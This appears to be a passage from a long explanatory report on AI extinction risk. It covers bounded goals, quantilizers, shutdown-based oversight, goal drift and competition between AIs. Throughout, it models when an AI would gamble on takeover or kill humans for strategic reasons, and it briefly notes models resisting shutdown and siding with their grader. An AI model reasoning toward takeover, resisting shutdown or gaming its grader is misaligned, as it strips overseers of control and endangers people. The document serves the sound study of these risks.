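Once the average is 15, the second term is zero, and the AI can improve its score only by reducing the variance. Pushing the variance close to zero takes an unusual amount of control over the world. The AI might build spare capacity, take over its suppliers and remove anyone who could interfere. Those people could eventually include most of humanity, since few nations would tolerate an AI that limited their power.

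The goal is tolerant only when the AI has little power. Suppose the factory makes 15 widgets a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, for an expected score of −2.25. Total control of the world would bring the score close to 0. But if the AI tried to take over and failed, people would shut it down, and with no widgets it would score −225. A takeover is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1%. A weak AI would keep running the factory, while a very powerful one might seize the world.

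Still, the AI can never gain more than 2.25 points by taking control, however powerful it becomes. If its goal also subtracted 3 points for killing humanity, it would never kill everyone just to make production more reliable. If the factory's output had a standard deviation of only 0.15, a penalty of 0.03 points would be enough. An AI that wanted as many widgets as possible would have no such limit on its gains.

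Replacing the exact target with a range also helps. If any number from 10 to 20 counted as a complete success, the original factory would miss the range on only about one day in 1,200, assuming its daily output follows a bell curve. The AI would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of failure was lower than about 1 in 1,200.

A few goals avoid the problem altogether. Vojtech Kovarik, who helped formulate Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, lists "take the shut-down action now" as an obvious exception to it, along with a goal that ranks all actions equally. Neither goal would be very useful. Designers also have to get an AI to adopt a bounded goal, and small language models often overshot clearly stated targets in the games described earlier.

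### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how an AI chooses actions, whatever its goal. Her design, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

Suppose the base distribution gives action a the probability D(a), and the action would kill everyone with probability h(a). The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest, so it can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as before. Its total risk of extinction is therefore

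Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]·h(a) = (base risk)/q,

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a. If the base risk is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) and q is 0.001, the risk is at most one in a million (10⁻⁶). The worst case is that every fatal action scores well enough to be in the top 0.1%.

This limit holds for any goal, however wrong, and however good the AI is at ranking actions. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's results, quantilizing is also the best strategy among those that limit expected costs in this way. It is one form that the principled limit on optimization sought by Maier and colleagues could take. In the earlier measure, a quantilizer applies log₂(1/q) bits of optimization:

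| Fraction kept (q) | Optimization | Maximum risk if the base risk is 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 20 bits | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 bits | No guarantee |

Developers would be tempted to move down this table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the risk level to a knob that seems to improve performance as people turn it, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

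The same arithmetic limits how much good a quantilizer can do. If only one in a trillion of the plans people might try would cure cancer, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would find a cure at most once in a billion attempts. To find a cure half the time, it would need a q of about two in a trillion, which is so small that the limit on risk becomes meaningless. Quantilizers are therefore most useful for tasks people already do well fairly often.

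### When the guarantee fails

If the base distribution has a 1% risk of extinction, a q of 0.001 guarantees nothing. A base that treats all possible actions as equally likely could be far worse, since almost no arrangement of matter contains living people. Such a base also doesn't discourage an AI from seeking power. Suppose an agent can reach ten outcomes and has to stay switched on for nine of them. If every ranking of the outcomes is equally likely, being switched off comes first in only a tenth of the rankings. Choosing at random from the top half of a ranking doesn't help, because the agent is still switched off only 10% of the time on average.

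In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result of this kind that covers quantilizers with a uniform base. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the result describes a tendency across many possible goals and doesn't show what any particular agent will do.

A more realistic base would be an AI trained to imitate people, but an imitator may give some probability to actions that people would never take. Suppose a person would never release a certain virus, but the imitator has seen too little evidence to rule this out and gives it a probability of one in 100,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could raise that to 1%. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses the same weakness in KL penalties and recommends a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action no more probability than the lowest given by any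 of its plausible models of the person. When the probabilities of all the actions add up to too little, it asks a human for help. If the imitator is pessimistic enough, the penalty restrains the AI at least as strongly as one based on the real person's behaviour. The drawback is that people may have to keep answering its requests.

Another weakness is that risk accumulates over repeated choices. If a quantilizer's risk is one in a million per choice, a million independent choices would bring the total risk to 63%, compared with 0.1% for people making the same choices at the base risk. A series of linked choices can be much worse. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten steps and people would take each one 10% of the time, so that they would complete the series about once in ten billion attempts. If each step ranks highest among the options at that point, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes all ten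 with certainty. Using the same quantilizer once, to choose a whole ten-step plan, would keep the risk to at most one in a billion, but it would reduce the total optimization from as much as 33 bits to 3.3.

A quantilizer might also build a successor that maximizes. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to pass on its restraint. According to MIRI's summary, however, it will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. That depends on whose behaviour the distribution represents, since building a powerful optimizer would be bizarre for most people but might be routine for an AI engineer.

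### Quantilizers in practice

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on the unscored good an action can do. Suppose half the base actions have hidden benefits worth a million points and half have hidden harms of the same size. These average to zero, so the base looks harmless, but the quantilizer might select only the harmful half. This problem disappears if people judge results solely by whether humanity survives, because an action's risk of extinction can't be negative, so a safe action can't cancel out a fatal one.

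Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the base. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its proxy reward for leaning forward. A system trained to maximize that reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizers on true reward in all three tasks. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in the hopping task, did much better than imitating the recordings. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee.

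A co-author of *Risk-Averse AIs*, commenting on the paper in Forethought's newsletter, called training a quantilizer an open problem. But best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used in their experiments, is closely related and already easy to build. It can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers has the same limit on risk as a quantilizer with q = 0.001. It is much harder to find a base distribution whose answers are both safe enough to trust and good enough to be worth optimizing.

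### Stopping when results get worse

Some versions of restraint rely on people watching the AI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that changing the proxy repeatedly can lead to the best possible state, if designers always choose the features whose changes currently matter most and least and keep the others fixed. Neth objects that designers who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. Neth's alternative, chill optimization, requires designers only to tell whether things are getting better or worse. They let the AI optimize the best proxy they have, switch the AI off when true value starts to fall, and try again with a better proxy.

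This might not leave people better off than when they started, since value could fall immediately, but it can keep a gradual decline from continuing. It depends on several conditions:

- The overseers notice a decline in time.
- They can tell whether the AI is responsible. A natural disaster or a hostile group might make things worse while the AI is helping.
- They are free to act. In public policy, legal or institutional reasons might keep a failing programme going.
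- The AI lets them switch it off.

Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting an AI to accept shutdown is easier than designing a perfect proxy for every situation. A more powerful AI is harder to shut down because it has more ways to prevent a shutdown or hide the reason for one.

Extinction may also come without a visible decline beforehand. In the railway example where a crash starts out as a one-in-a-million event, expected value falls gradually, but overseers would see only individual outcomes. At k = 100, the chance of a crash is about 6%, so overseers would have a slightly better than even chance of seeing ten good results in a row. Railway operators can learn from a first crash, which wouldn't be possible after extinction.

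Chill optimization is therefore more promising against the slow loss of farmland or a warming climate than against a sudden attack. Overseers could respond to a slow harm well before it became fatal, if they still had the power to stop the AI.

### Rules and values that depend on context

So far, the AI has always ranked outcomes or actions and chosen from the top. An AI that follows a rule such as "never deceive anyone" might not work like this. *Extinction Risks from AI* allows its hypothesis to cover goals based on moral rules, provided the rules rank actions well enough to pick out a best one. Kovarik has suggested elsewhere that an AI guided by rules or virtues may not be optimizing a goal in the usual sense. If it won't trade some things it values for others, extreme versions of Goodhart's law might not apply.

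Whether a rule would hold under strong optimization depends largely on whether it is one of the AI's own motives or an external restriction. *Extinction Risks from AI* argues that a powerful AI would get around restrictions, but this assumes the AI has a goal that the restrictions interfere with. An AI that didn't want to deceive people would have no reason to look for a loophole in a rule against deception. Even so, a rule against killing might not cover unintended deaths, such as those from industrial heat, and extending it to forbid any risk of death would rule out nearly every action.

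Alex Turner, the alignment researcher who worked with Tadepalli on power-seeking, argues more generally that values don't need to withstand extreme optimization. He thinks valuing something consists of many small influences on a person's decisions, each active in certain situations. A person who likes candy may reach for it when hungry, plan trips to buy it and salivate at the word. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still like candy, and wouldn't start relentlessly pursuing a distorted version of it.

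Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about doing whatever the mother would judge to be hard work. As the second child becomes cleverer, it has more reason to look for plans that fool her, so her judgement would have to be right about every plan the child could imagine. The first child has no reason to fool her, because that wouldn't get any work done.

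The same reasoning applies to an AI that values making diamonds. Suppose it could imagine a scheme persuasive enough to make it wrongly expect diamonds. If it can predict that thinking about such schemes leads to mistakes, it will avoid doing so, because mistakes mean fewer diamonds. It may still make errors, but it doesn't search for them. In Turner's terms, the AI's values direct its optimization rather than being its target.

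This seriously challenges the claim that any error in a goal becomes fatal at high power. The spikes that Cross and colleagues added to their goals are dangerous because the optimizer finds the highest point wherever it is. An AI that thinks of plans in the ordinary way and avoids misleading itself might never reach one.

Turner describes how a certain kind of mind would work but doesn't show that training produces such minds. Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made one model side more with its grader, and this behavior resembles the second child's more than the first's. Turner also accepts that a superintelligent AI that valued paperclips and cared nothing for people would kill them. So Turner's argument makes it less important for an AI's concern for humans to be exact, but the AI still has to care about them to some degree.

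New abilities could also put an AI in situations where its values were never tested during training. The AI that replaced people with more agreeable replicas understood exactly what it was doing and approved of it. Self-awareness protects an AI from making mistakes by its own standards, but it doesn't help people if those standards rank something else above them.

### Competition from unrestrained AIs

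Even if a restrained goal stayed tolerant at every level of power, AIs that held it might not be the ones that ended up with power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*

A common reply is Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which is that agents with good values are at no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do. Someone who wants a happy universe can gather resources exactly as a paperclip maximizer would, then use them differently.

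Carlsmith gives several reasons why restrained agents might lose to less restrained rivals. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a rival that does both. An agent that protects humans has something fragile to defend, and a cautious one may lose to a rival that doesn't stop to think. Quantilizers would be further handicapped because they can use only plans that their base distribution already makes reasonably likely.

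The hardest rivals to match are what Carlsmith calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer would prefer to save the galaxy for paperclips, so it would have a reason to agree to a slower race. Locusts value the race itself, so they wouldn't gain from a deal to end it.

How much a 1% speed advantage matters depends on where two civilizations start. If they set out from the same place, the faster one arrives everywhere first. If they start far apart and expand toward each other, the faster one covers only about 50.2% of the distance between them before they meet.

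Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require people to prevent locusts from arising or growing strong. That could mean limits on space travel, weapons or the creation of new minds, and he warns that the power to enforce such limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation. He is also unsure whether such control is possible.

One audience member objected that rivals with bad values have scruples and weaknesses too, so the strategy-stealing assumption could fail in favour of good agents. Carlsmith conceded that it was "a little cheat-sy" to choose the most dangerous competitor from all possible value systems. Real rivals might not include a pure locust. Another audience member suggested that everyone else could agree to ban locusts. Carlsmith accepted that this would help if only a narrow range of values turned out to be so competitive.

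A commenter on the transcript guessed that there is about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, and that leaving locusts unchecked would therefore lose only about 20% of the future's value. Which is easier matters even more for human survival than for that value. An AI that protected humans could still hold the solar system after losing the race for distant galaxies, if defence is easier. If attack is easier, the AI might have to stop dangerous rivals before they grew, using the powers that Carlsmith fears.

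Competition on Earth could be decided much sooner, while industries are still doubling quickly and an AI that pauses briefly to protect people can lose much of its share. Restraint would then be safest if every powerful AI had it, or if the restrained AIs were already strong enough to defend people against the others.

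## Does survival depend more on power and appetite than on the direction in which goals drift?

An AI's goals may change during training, when it reflects on what it wants, or when it designs a successor. Whether the direction of the change matters depends on the shape of the region of goals that humans could survive if the AI were very powerful. People in this debate imagine two very different shapes.

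### A thin region or a wide one

On one view, humans could survive very few of the goals an AI might have. Cross and colleagues note that a core argument for AI danger assumes that human value is fragile, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold a similar view about survival. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a web page for their book, treats human survival after a takeover as a niche scenario. They expect the AI to consume the Earth "in pursuit of some end", almost regardless of what that end is.

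Suppose a goal has 20 features and humans survive only if each one stays within a certain distance of its ideal value. Random drift moves each feature independently, by an amount whose standard deviation equals that distance. Any one feature stays in range 68% of the time, but all 20 stay in range in only about one in 2,000 cases. A consistent push in any direction would make the odds worse. People could then stay safe only by preventing drift or limiting the AI's power.

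On the other view, an AI that cares even slightly about people would let them survive, so humans could survive a wide range of AI goals. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, finds it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. If he is right, an AI could switch its goal from paperclips to staples or symphonies without endangering anyone, as long as it would still give up the few resources that human survival requires. The dangerous changes would be those that remove or reverse its concern for people.

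Survival then depends almost entirely on the direction of the drift. Suppose 10,000 numbers describe an AI's goal, and one of them, which starts at 0.05, is its concern for humans. A random drift of total length 1 typically changes each number by about 0.01, so it would push that concern below zero less than one time in a million. A drift of length 0.06 that only lowers that number would always push it below zero.

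Even if most possible changes to an AI's goals are fatal, the likely ones may not be. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) cites the researcher Katja Grace's example of human faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, so in one sense faces are fragile. But image generators almost never produce noseless faces, because their training doesn't lead to that kind of mistake.

The comparison is less reassuring about drift after training. An image generator learns from many photographs of faces with noses, but a powerful AI revising its own goals may have nothing similar to correct it. Yudkowsky argues that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, while nothing in the world similarly corrects goals that people would dislike.

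### A toy case of drift

In an illustrative model with made-up numbers, the weight an AI gives to human survival after drift follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and humans live if the weight exceeds a threshold c. The average weight reflects the direction of drift, while c reflects how much the AI would lose by sparing people. That loss depends on the AI's appetite, its power and how much people threaten it.

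| Average weight after drift | Survival at c = 0 | Survival at c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 0.10 | 84% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.6% |
| −0.20 | 2.3% | Under 0.0001% |

In the first three rows, the threshold matters far more than the average. But if drift turns the AI against people, with an average of −0.20, survival is only 2.3% even at c = 0. Survival is the same with an average of 0.10 at c = 0.3, because it depends only on the gap between the average and the threshold.

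Which factor matters more depends on how much each one varies in reality. If a patient and secure AI could spare humans using a billionth of its resources, the threshold would be close to zero, and survival would depend on whether drift left any concern for people. An AI that was impatient or in a race with others might have a threshold so high that nobody would survive even if its goals drifted in a favourable direction.

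The direction of drift matters more as time passes. Suppose the weight starts at 0.2, the threshold stays at zero, and random drift continues, with a standard deviation of 0.1 over one period. Extinction is permanent, so humans survive only if the weight never reaches zero. The next table adds a consistent drift of 0.05 per period, either toward zero or away from it.

| Consistent drift | Survival for 4 periods | Survival for 100 periods | Survival forever |
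|---|---|---|---|
| Towards caring | 91% | 86% | 86% |
| None | 68% | 16% | 0% |
| Away from caring | 33% | Almost 0% | 0% |

Over one period, the consistent part is only half the size of the typical random change. The consistent part eventually dominates because it grows in proportion to time, while the spread of the random part grows only with the square root of time. With no consistent drift, the weight is certain to reach zero eventually. An AI could avoid this by fixing its goals permanently. The outcome would then depend on how much it cared about people at that point.

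### Why danger may not rise steadily with power

The threshold needn't rise with an AI's power, because a stronger AI has less to fear from people. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano notes that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out its threats. Greenblatt adds that an AI might kill most of the survivors to keep its position if it took over without gaining complete control.

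In a simple model, an AI scores 1 if it stays in power and 0 if it loses power, plus 0.01 if humans survive. It kills humans if it can do so reliably and if leaving them alive would give them more than a 1% chance of overthrowing it.

| AI's power | Chance that humans overthrow it | Can it kill everyone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | No | Humans survive |
| Medium | 5% | Yes | It kills them |
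| Very high | One in a billion | Yes | It spares them |

In this model, the direction of drift matters most when the AI is very powerful, and power matters most in the middle of its range. At medium power, humans would survive only if drift raised the AI's concern for them from 0.01 to above 0.05. At very high power, any concern above a billionth is enough, but an AI whose concern had drifted to zero would kill everyone to remove even a one-in-a-billion risk.

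The low-power row is plausible because killing every human is hard. Scientific American argues that even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in all, it would probably not cause extinction. People are too numerous and widely dispersed, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. One of Greenblatt's commenters feared that an AI might still start a nuclear war to take over, by hacking or by faking orders from leaders, if enough robots would survive to rebuild. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. A weak AI that tried and failed to exterminate people would also warn the survivors.

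Another commenter thought that killing for strategic reasons was by far the most plausible route to extinction. An AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. It could remove these threats by releasing an engineered virus as soon as robots could keep its infrastructure running. On this view, humanity would survive only if one AI quickly became so powerful that people were no threat to it.

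Greenblatt replied that an AI could build up power gradually. He argued that killing large numbers of people early would provoke a stronger response, and that killing them after the AI had won would gain it little. He also questioned whether killing 90% of people would improve its chances much more than killing 30%.

Greenblatt was partly persuaded by the history of coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's population. Critics objected that human rulers need people to rule. Greenblatt answered that rulers of mineral-rich countries need very few of their citizens. But those rulers still need miners and soldiers, while an AI with enough robots would need nobody, so coups are weak evidence of how many people an AI takeover would kill.

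The number of AIs may matter too. Greenblatt expects that having more rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from killing large numbers of people. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance of benefiting, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one would. The critic who feared a virus thought the power of the leading AI mattered more than the number of AIs.

Soares doubts that even a very powerful AI could safely ignore people, because people could build another superintelligence. He thinks taking humans apart would be easier than watching them all and stopping every attempt. One commenter replied that several superintelligent AI guards per person would use little energy compared with what human bodies need. Even if guarding took 10 kilowatts per person, 100 times the power of a human body, the total for eight billion people would be about two parts in ten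 trillion of the Sun's output. A very powerful AI could easily spare that much, but it would have no reason to unless it cared at least slightly about people.

Other dangers increase with power, because a stronger AI can build faster, heat the planet sooner and block more sunlight. If it cares nothing for people, extinction probably becomes more likely with every increase in power. The danger falls at the highest levels of power only if the AI still cares a little about humans.

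### Does the argument apply to humans too?

Extremal Goodhart is the main theoretical reason to expect the region of goals humans could survive to be thin. In the version Carlsmith reconstructs, once a proxy stops tracking true value, a world's score on the proxy gives no information about how good that world is, so the highest-scoring world should on average be about as good as a random one.

This argument applies to people as well as AI. People have different values, so if small differences are enough, most people should look like paperclip maximizers to one another. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might leave it empty.

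Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison between moral systems and train lines in the San Francisco area. On one stretch of the rail network, every train goes to the same place, but farther on the lines separate and end on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, most moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they lead to very different worlds when people apply them without limit.

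The argument even applies to one person over time. Reading a book or falling in love can change someone's values slightly. If every slight change were ruinous, a person could save the future only by becoming dictator of the universe immediately, before their values changed again. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this. Carlsmith objects that the argument either proves too much or needs a further premise to explain why differences between humans are less dangerous than differences between humans and AIs.

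One such premise is that people would agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He also notes that Soares expects the first artificial minds to have messy, conflicting motives and final goals that depend on how they resolve those conflicts, which describes humans fairly well too.

A commenter on the essay proposed a different premise, that one person's values may include a concern for whatever other people want. If so, the commenter argued, optimization can't completely separate the two sets of values. Another commenter imagined a world in which everyone wants plenty of food for themselves and nobody cares if others starve. These people could still all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. The AI's goal would only have to include each person's values, which is easier because each person can eat only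 so much.

These examples suggest that how similar two sets of values are overall is a poor guide to whether humans would survive. The two kinds of utilitarian differ only slightly in theory, but one might want a universe with nobody in it. Two people who disagree about religion, politics and the meaning of happiness may both be horrified by the idea of killing everyone else. Carlsmith thinks that many humans with absolute power would do much better than a paperclip maximizer, partly because they wouldn't kill everyone. A small drift in an AI's goals could therefore be fatal if it removed the objection to killing everyone, and a large one could be harmless if it didn't.

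Some readers accepted the conclusion about humans. One argued that nobody should trust anyone, including themselves, with unlimited power. On this reading, the argument doesn't prove too much, and the main danger is unlimited power, whoever holds it.

Carlsmith partly agrees, and suggests that the alignment problem is largely "a story about the balance of power". People have never shared a single goal, and they coexist partly because nobody is strong enough to impose their values on everyone else. But he warns that having several powerful AIs wouldn't by itself protect humans. An AI that wanted staples and another that wanted thumbtacks might make a deal with each other and leave humans out.

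### Population growth and the balance of power

Another of Carlsmith's readers used population growth to test the idea that adding powerful agents with different values is bad for those already here. If that were true, population growth would be bad for us too, since every new person has different values and reduces our share of the world's power. But the reader doubted that people today would be better off if Earth had 800 million people instead of eight billion, because a larger population brings more trade, specialization and invention.

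The reader extended this to two other worlds. One had 80 billion agents, 90% of them AIs with roughly human abilities. The other had eight billion AIs, each nine times as powerful as a person. In both, humans would hold about a tenth of the total power. The reader saw no general reason to expect humans to be worse off, unless the AIs were warlike, stayed outside human culture or united against people.

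A critic replied that people's values overlap in ways that matter. Almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and most people care about others at least a little. If 90% of the population lied, stole and killed whenever they could get away with it, life would be terrible for everyone else.

The first reader answered that even selfish people usually obey the law and trade honestly, because they fear punishment and want others to deal with them again. The critic thought this underestimated how much an economy depends on people behaving decently when nobody is watching.

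The population argument works best when power is spread widely. A selfish baker sells bread because customers can go elsewhere and the police can make arrests. An AI that could defeat everyone else combined wouldn't face those limits, so its goals would matter far more. The argument is good evidence that agents of similar strength can survive having different values, but poor evidence about whether humans would survive an AI takeover.

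### Does fragility require extreme optimization?

In later work, Carlsmith asks whether optimization has to be extreme before small differences in values become ruinous. He suggests thinking about an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. Under mild optimization, it might behave much like an AI with the right ideas. The two would behave very differently only when they searched for much stranger options. The usual example, the paperclip maximizer, doesn't help to answer the question, because its goal is so far from human values that even a weak attempt to make paperclips produces almost nothing that people want.

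Carlsmith suspects that goals may differ in how intensely they drive an agent, apart from how capable the agent is. Many people instead assume that any superintelligent AI would optimize to an extreme, since it could achieve whatever it wanted. Some differences between goals are harmless at any intensity. For example, an AI that maximizes paperclips fully satisfies someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist.

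The distinction affects whether an AI would try to take over. Suppose it values the world after a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and leaving humans in charge at v. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is greater than v. If its values are close enough to ours that a human-run future gives it 99% of what it wants, it needs better than a 99% chance of success, but if it sees that future as nearly worthless, a 2% chance may be enough.

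So the direction of drift can affect when an AI becomes dangerous as well as what it does with its power. Drift away from human values gives a relatively weak AI a reason to gamble on takeover. But Carlsmith notes that if takeover were certain to succeed, an AI might do it just to gain the last 1%. He suggests that people could raise v by credibly promising to share power, which would work best with AIs that are easy to satisfy.

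### What happened to other species

Other animals have already lived alongside a much more capable species. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses their fate as one of several reference classes (groups of comparable past events) for estimating the risk of human extinction from superhuman AI. The comparisons include humans, great apes, other primates and mammals that people introduced to new places.

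| Comparison | Share that died out, or probably will |
|---|---|
| Groups (genera) of large animals, after humans arrived | 67% |
| Species of large animals, after humans arrived | 50% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% |
| Species of large animals, averaged over eight great ape species | 6.3% |
| Bird species, for each predatory mammal introduced to an island | 0.6% |
| Species of large animals, averaged over 450 primate species | 0.1% |
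| Bird species, for each plant-eating mammal introduced to an island | 0% |

The summary gives a weighted average of 6.7% for the first 50 years after such a species appears, adjusted for the faster pace of AI. The weighted geometric mean, which gives small estimates more influence, is 0.5%. The detailed section gives 8.2% and 0.9% for the same quantities without explaining the difference.

The widest gaps come from the choice of which species to average over. To average over the great apes, Freitas-Groff divides the human figure by eight, because the other seven species don't seem to have driven anything to extinction. Dividing by 450 to cover all primates makes the figure nearly zero. These averages may be reasonable for estimating what happens when a somewhat clever new species appears. But if the AI has already taken over, it resembles humans much more than gorillas, so the figures of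 50% and 67% are more relevant.

Even those figures have weaknesses. Many large animals died out soon after humans arrived, but scientists still disagree about how much a changing climate contributed. Large animals also breed slowly and often live in small areas, while humans live almost everywhere and can plan to protect themselves. Humans mostly destroyed other species by hunting them, spreading disease or taking over their habitat, which may not be how an AI would endanger people. The weights are also subjective, and Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough.

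The history of other species mostly suggests that power and appetite matter. People who hunted mammoths presumably wanted meat and had nothing against mammoths. They also had very little power by modern standards, so a species doesn't need overwhelming power to destroy others. But some horses survived the arrival of the car because people kept them for reasons other than transport, which suggests that the direction of goals matters too.

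Freitas-Groff's wider set of comparisons, which includes past inventions, governments and other threats to humanity, also separates extinction from loss of control. The average probabilities of AI causing human extinction by 2070 range from about 0.03% to 4%. The share of humanity's present resources that AI is expected to control is much larger, about 16% to 26%. Both ranges include futures in which AI never takes over, so they don't conflict with Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover.

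### When drift changes appetite

In the toy cases, an AI's concern for humans and the threshold that concern must exceed were separate, but drift could change both. A goal that once required a few factories might come to require every star within reach, even if the AI's concern for humans stayed the same.

Training may increase an AI's power and appetite together. Maier and colleagues argue that as developers optimize AI systems for performance, generality and autonomy, they favour behaviour that keeps a system running and improves its abilities, because this gives the system more ways to perform well. Such behaviour starts as a means to other ends, but an AI might come to value it for its own sake.

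An AI with many motives will use up everything it can reach if even one of them is insatiable. Carlsmith points out that most of the resources it uses will eventually go to whichever motive is hardest to satisfy. For instance, an AI might get 99 points of utility from projects that need a single star and one more point from spreading paperclips across the universe. It would accept little risk to take over, because it could get nearly everything it wanted without doing so. But if it did take over, it would use the rest of the universe for paperclips.

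Christiano argues that a messy mind probably has at least one minor preference that favours human survival. By the same reasoning, it probably also has at least one that always benefits from more resources, which complicates his argument. One of Greenblatt's commenters gave a 50% chance that AIs would end up maximizing their strongest motive. If they did, their minor motives might disappear, including any concern for people.

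Even a change in what an AI finds useful could raise the threshold. Another commenter assumed that keeping one person alive takes matter equal to 100 times the mass of an 80-kilogram body, and estimated that an advanced AI using that matter could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years. For an AI that came to value computation without limit, using that matter to keep a person alive would be an enormous waste. Drift could also reduce an AI's appetite. Greenblatt says some AIs might dislike change, although others might expand anyway unless something stopped them.

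The two effects are more dangerous if they tend to occur together. Suppose the average concern for humans is 0.3, the average threshold is 0.1, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1. If they vary independently, humans die in about 8% of cases. If AIs with larger appetites always care less about people, humans die in about 16% of cases, although the averages are the same.
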